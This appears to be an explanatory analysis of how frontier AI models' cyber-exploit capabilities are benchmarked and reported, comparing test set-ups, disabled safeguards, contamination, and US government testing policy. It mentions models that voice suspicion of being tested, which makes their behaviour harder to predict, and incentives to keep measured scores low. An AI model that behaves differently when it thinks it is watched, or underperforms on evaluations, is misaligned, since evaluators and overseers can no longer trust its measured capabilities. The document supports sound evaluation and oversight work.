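Cheng and colleagues announced results from three exploit tests together, but the set-ups differed in almost every respect. The table shows what they disclosed about the Mythos Preview runs. A dagger marks details from Wang and colleagues' paper on ExploitGym.

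| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SCONE-bench (smart contracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's filters | Not stated | Off† | Not stated |
| Refusal training | Not stated | Kept† | Not stated |
| Extra fine-tuning for the test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompt | Same for all models, with and without coaching | Described as the same for all models, but Mythos Preview had an extra file† | Find a flaw and write an exploit that steals the funds |
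| Scaffold | Same for all models | Claude Code | Anthropic's own, since published |
| Attempts per task | Three in each condition | One† | Eight |
| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | Two hours | Not stated |
| Check for copying or recall | Varied memory layouts and a scan of transcripts | AI judge† | Only exploits reported after the training cutoff |

Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is better than disclosing only the set-up, because outsiders can look for errors that the company missed.

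Later announcements usually say that the filters were off. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, Anthropic said this about four cyber tests in its Opus 5 system card. For three of them, including ExploitGym, the wording was that "our default security mitigations" were off. The blog post takes this to mean the model's safeguards, and the word "our" supports that reading. But ExploitGym can also be run with the target's defences off, and security researchers call those mitigations too. A clearer statement would list the disabled model safeguards and the disabled target defences separately.

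Developers can avoid refusals that come from a model's training by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 on running covert influence campaigns. A developer that reports an exploit score should say whether it used such a version.

The Mythos 5.2 announcement also shows why readers need to know about contamination. In a test called CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards disabled. This is a gain of 8.3 percentage points, which can also be described as 10 per cent more flaws found or 44 per cent fewer missed. The test measures whether models can find flaws, not whether they can exploit them. The models' training data may also have included information about some of the flaws, so a separate score for the newest ones would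 be more informative.

User reports are a useful check on such scores. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 got roughly double the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching Firefox for flaws, even though earlier rounds had left fewer to find. This suggests a larger improvement than the benchmark does, although Mozilla was also measuring how well the models found flaws.

### What do governments ask for?

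The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave US agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

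Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by its August deadline. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the framework and that its standards were unknown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the company nor the government has to publish the result.

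The order sets a capability threshold, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A series of small improvements could escape review under that standard, just as it could if each model were compared only with the one before. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, provided that it doesn't move up as models improve.

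There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that publishing them could show adversaries which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also helps keep the tasks out of training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar precaution in July, when it launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps sequestered, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

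Hickok objects that the public can't find out where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes giving an assessment role to federally funded research centres, which already work with classified material and don't depend on money from the developers. These centres could provide an independent check while keeping the tasks secret. The government could also publish how many attempts and what budget it allows, which would give adversaries little help.

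CAISI, which is part of NIST, has published much more specific guidance. It recommends that testers publish transcripts or, if they can't, at least their set-up and how they looked for cheating. It also recommends that test designers specify which tools and what internet access models should have. CAISI learned the value of this from its work on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It had allowed internet access while other testers had not, and it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

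Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in tests by the UK's AISI, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two out of ten attempts. AISI warned that the result doesn't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model, and that the simulation had no active defenders. The result shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are far too few to show how reliably. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

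### Which score should developers report?

Testers can report the score of a bare model, the best score they achieved, or a range of scores under different conditions. Bare-model scores are easier to compare. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation at each step (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A standard set-up also gives developers less room to influence the result. A company that faces stricter rules whenever its best score crosses a threshold has an incentive not to try hard to raise that score.

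The argument for judging risk by a model's best score is that underestimating the model can be more dangerous than overestimating it. A developer can't recall open weights if attackers later get more out of the model than the testers did. A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

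But a best score has no natural upper limit, since testers can nearly always spend more. For a company worried about novices, it could seriously overestimate the risk.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, show why a range is useful. With its cyber safeguards off, it ran its own code in four of 410 attempts on V8 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). That is a success rate of 1 per cent. If the model made ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, it exploited between one and four of them at least once, or 2 to 10 per cent. That share is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can try each flaw ten times, while the 1 per cent rate applies to an attacker who gets only one try.

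A range can also show a difference between models that a single score would hide. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, keeping up on a two-hour budget but falling behind at six hours. A company that saw only the two-hour results might give both models similar safeguards. The six-hour results are a reason to treat Mythos 5 as more dangerous when an attacker is willing to run it for longer.

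The most useful report would give the bare score and the best score, with the cost and expertise needed to reach each. A range without these conditions doesn't help, because readers can pick whichever end they prefer. Regulators could use the bare score to compare models and the best score to set safeguards against well-resourced attackers. They could also require a minimum budget, a minimum number of attempts and a competent scaffold, to stop developers from lowering the best score by putting little effort into the tests.
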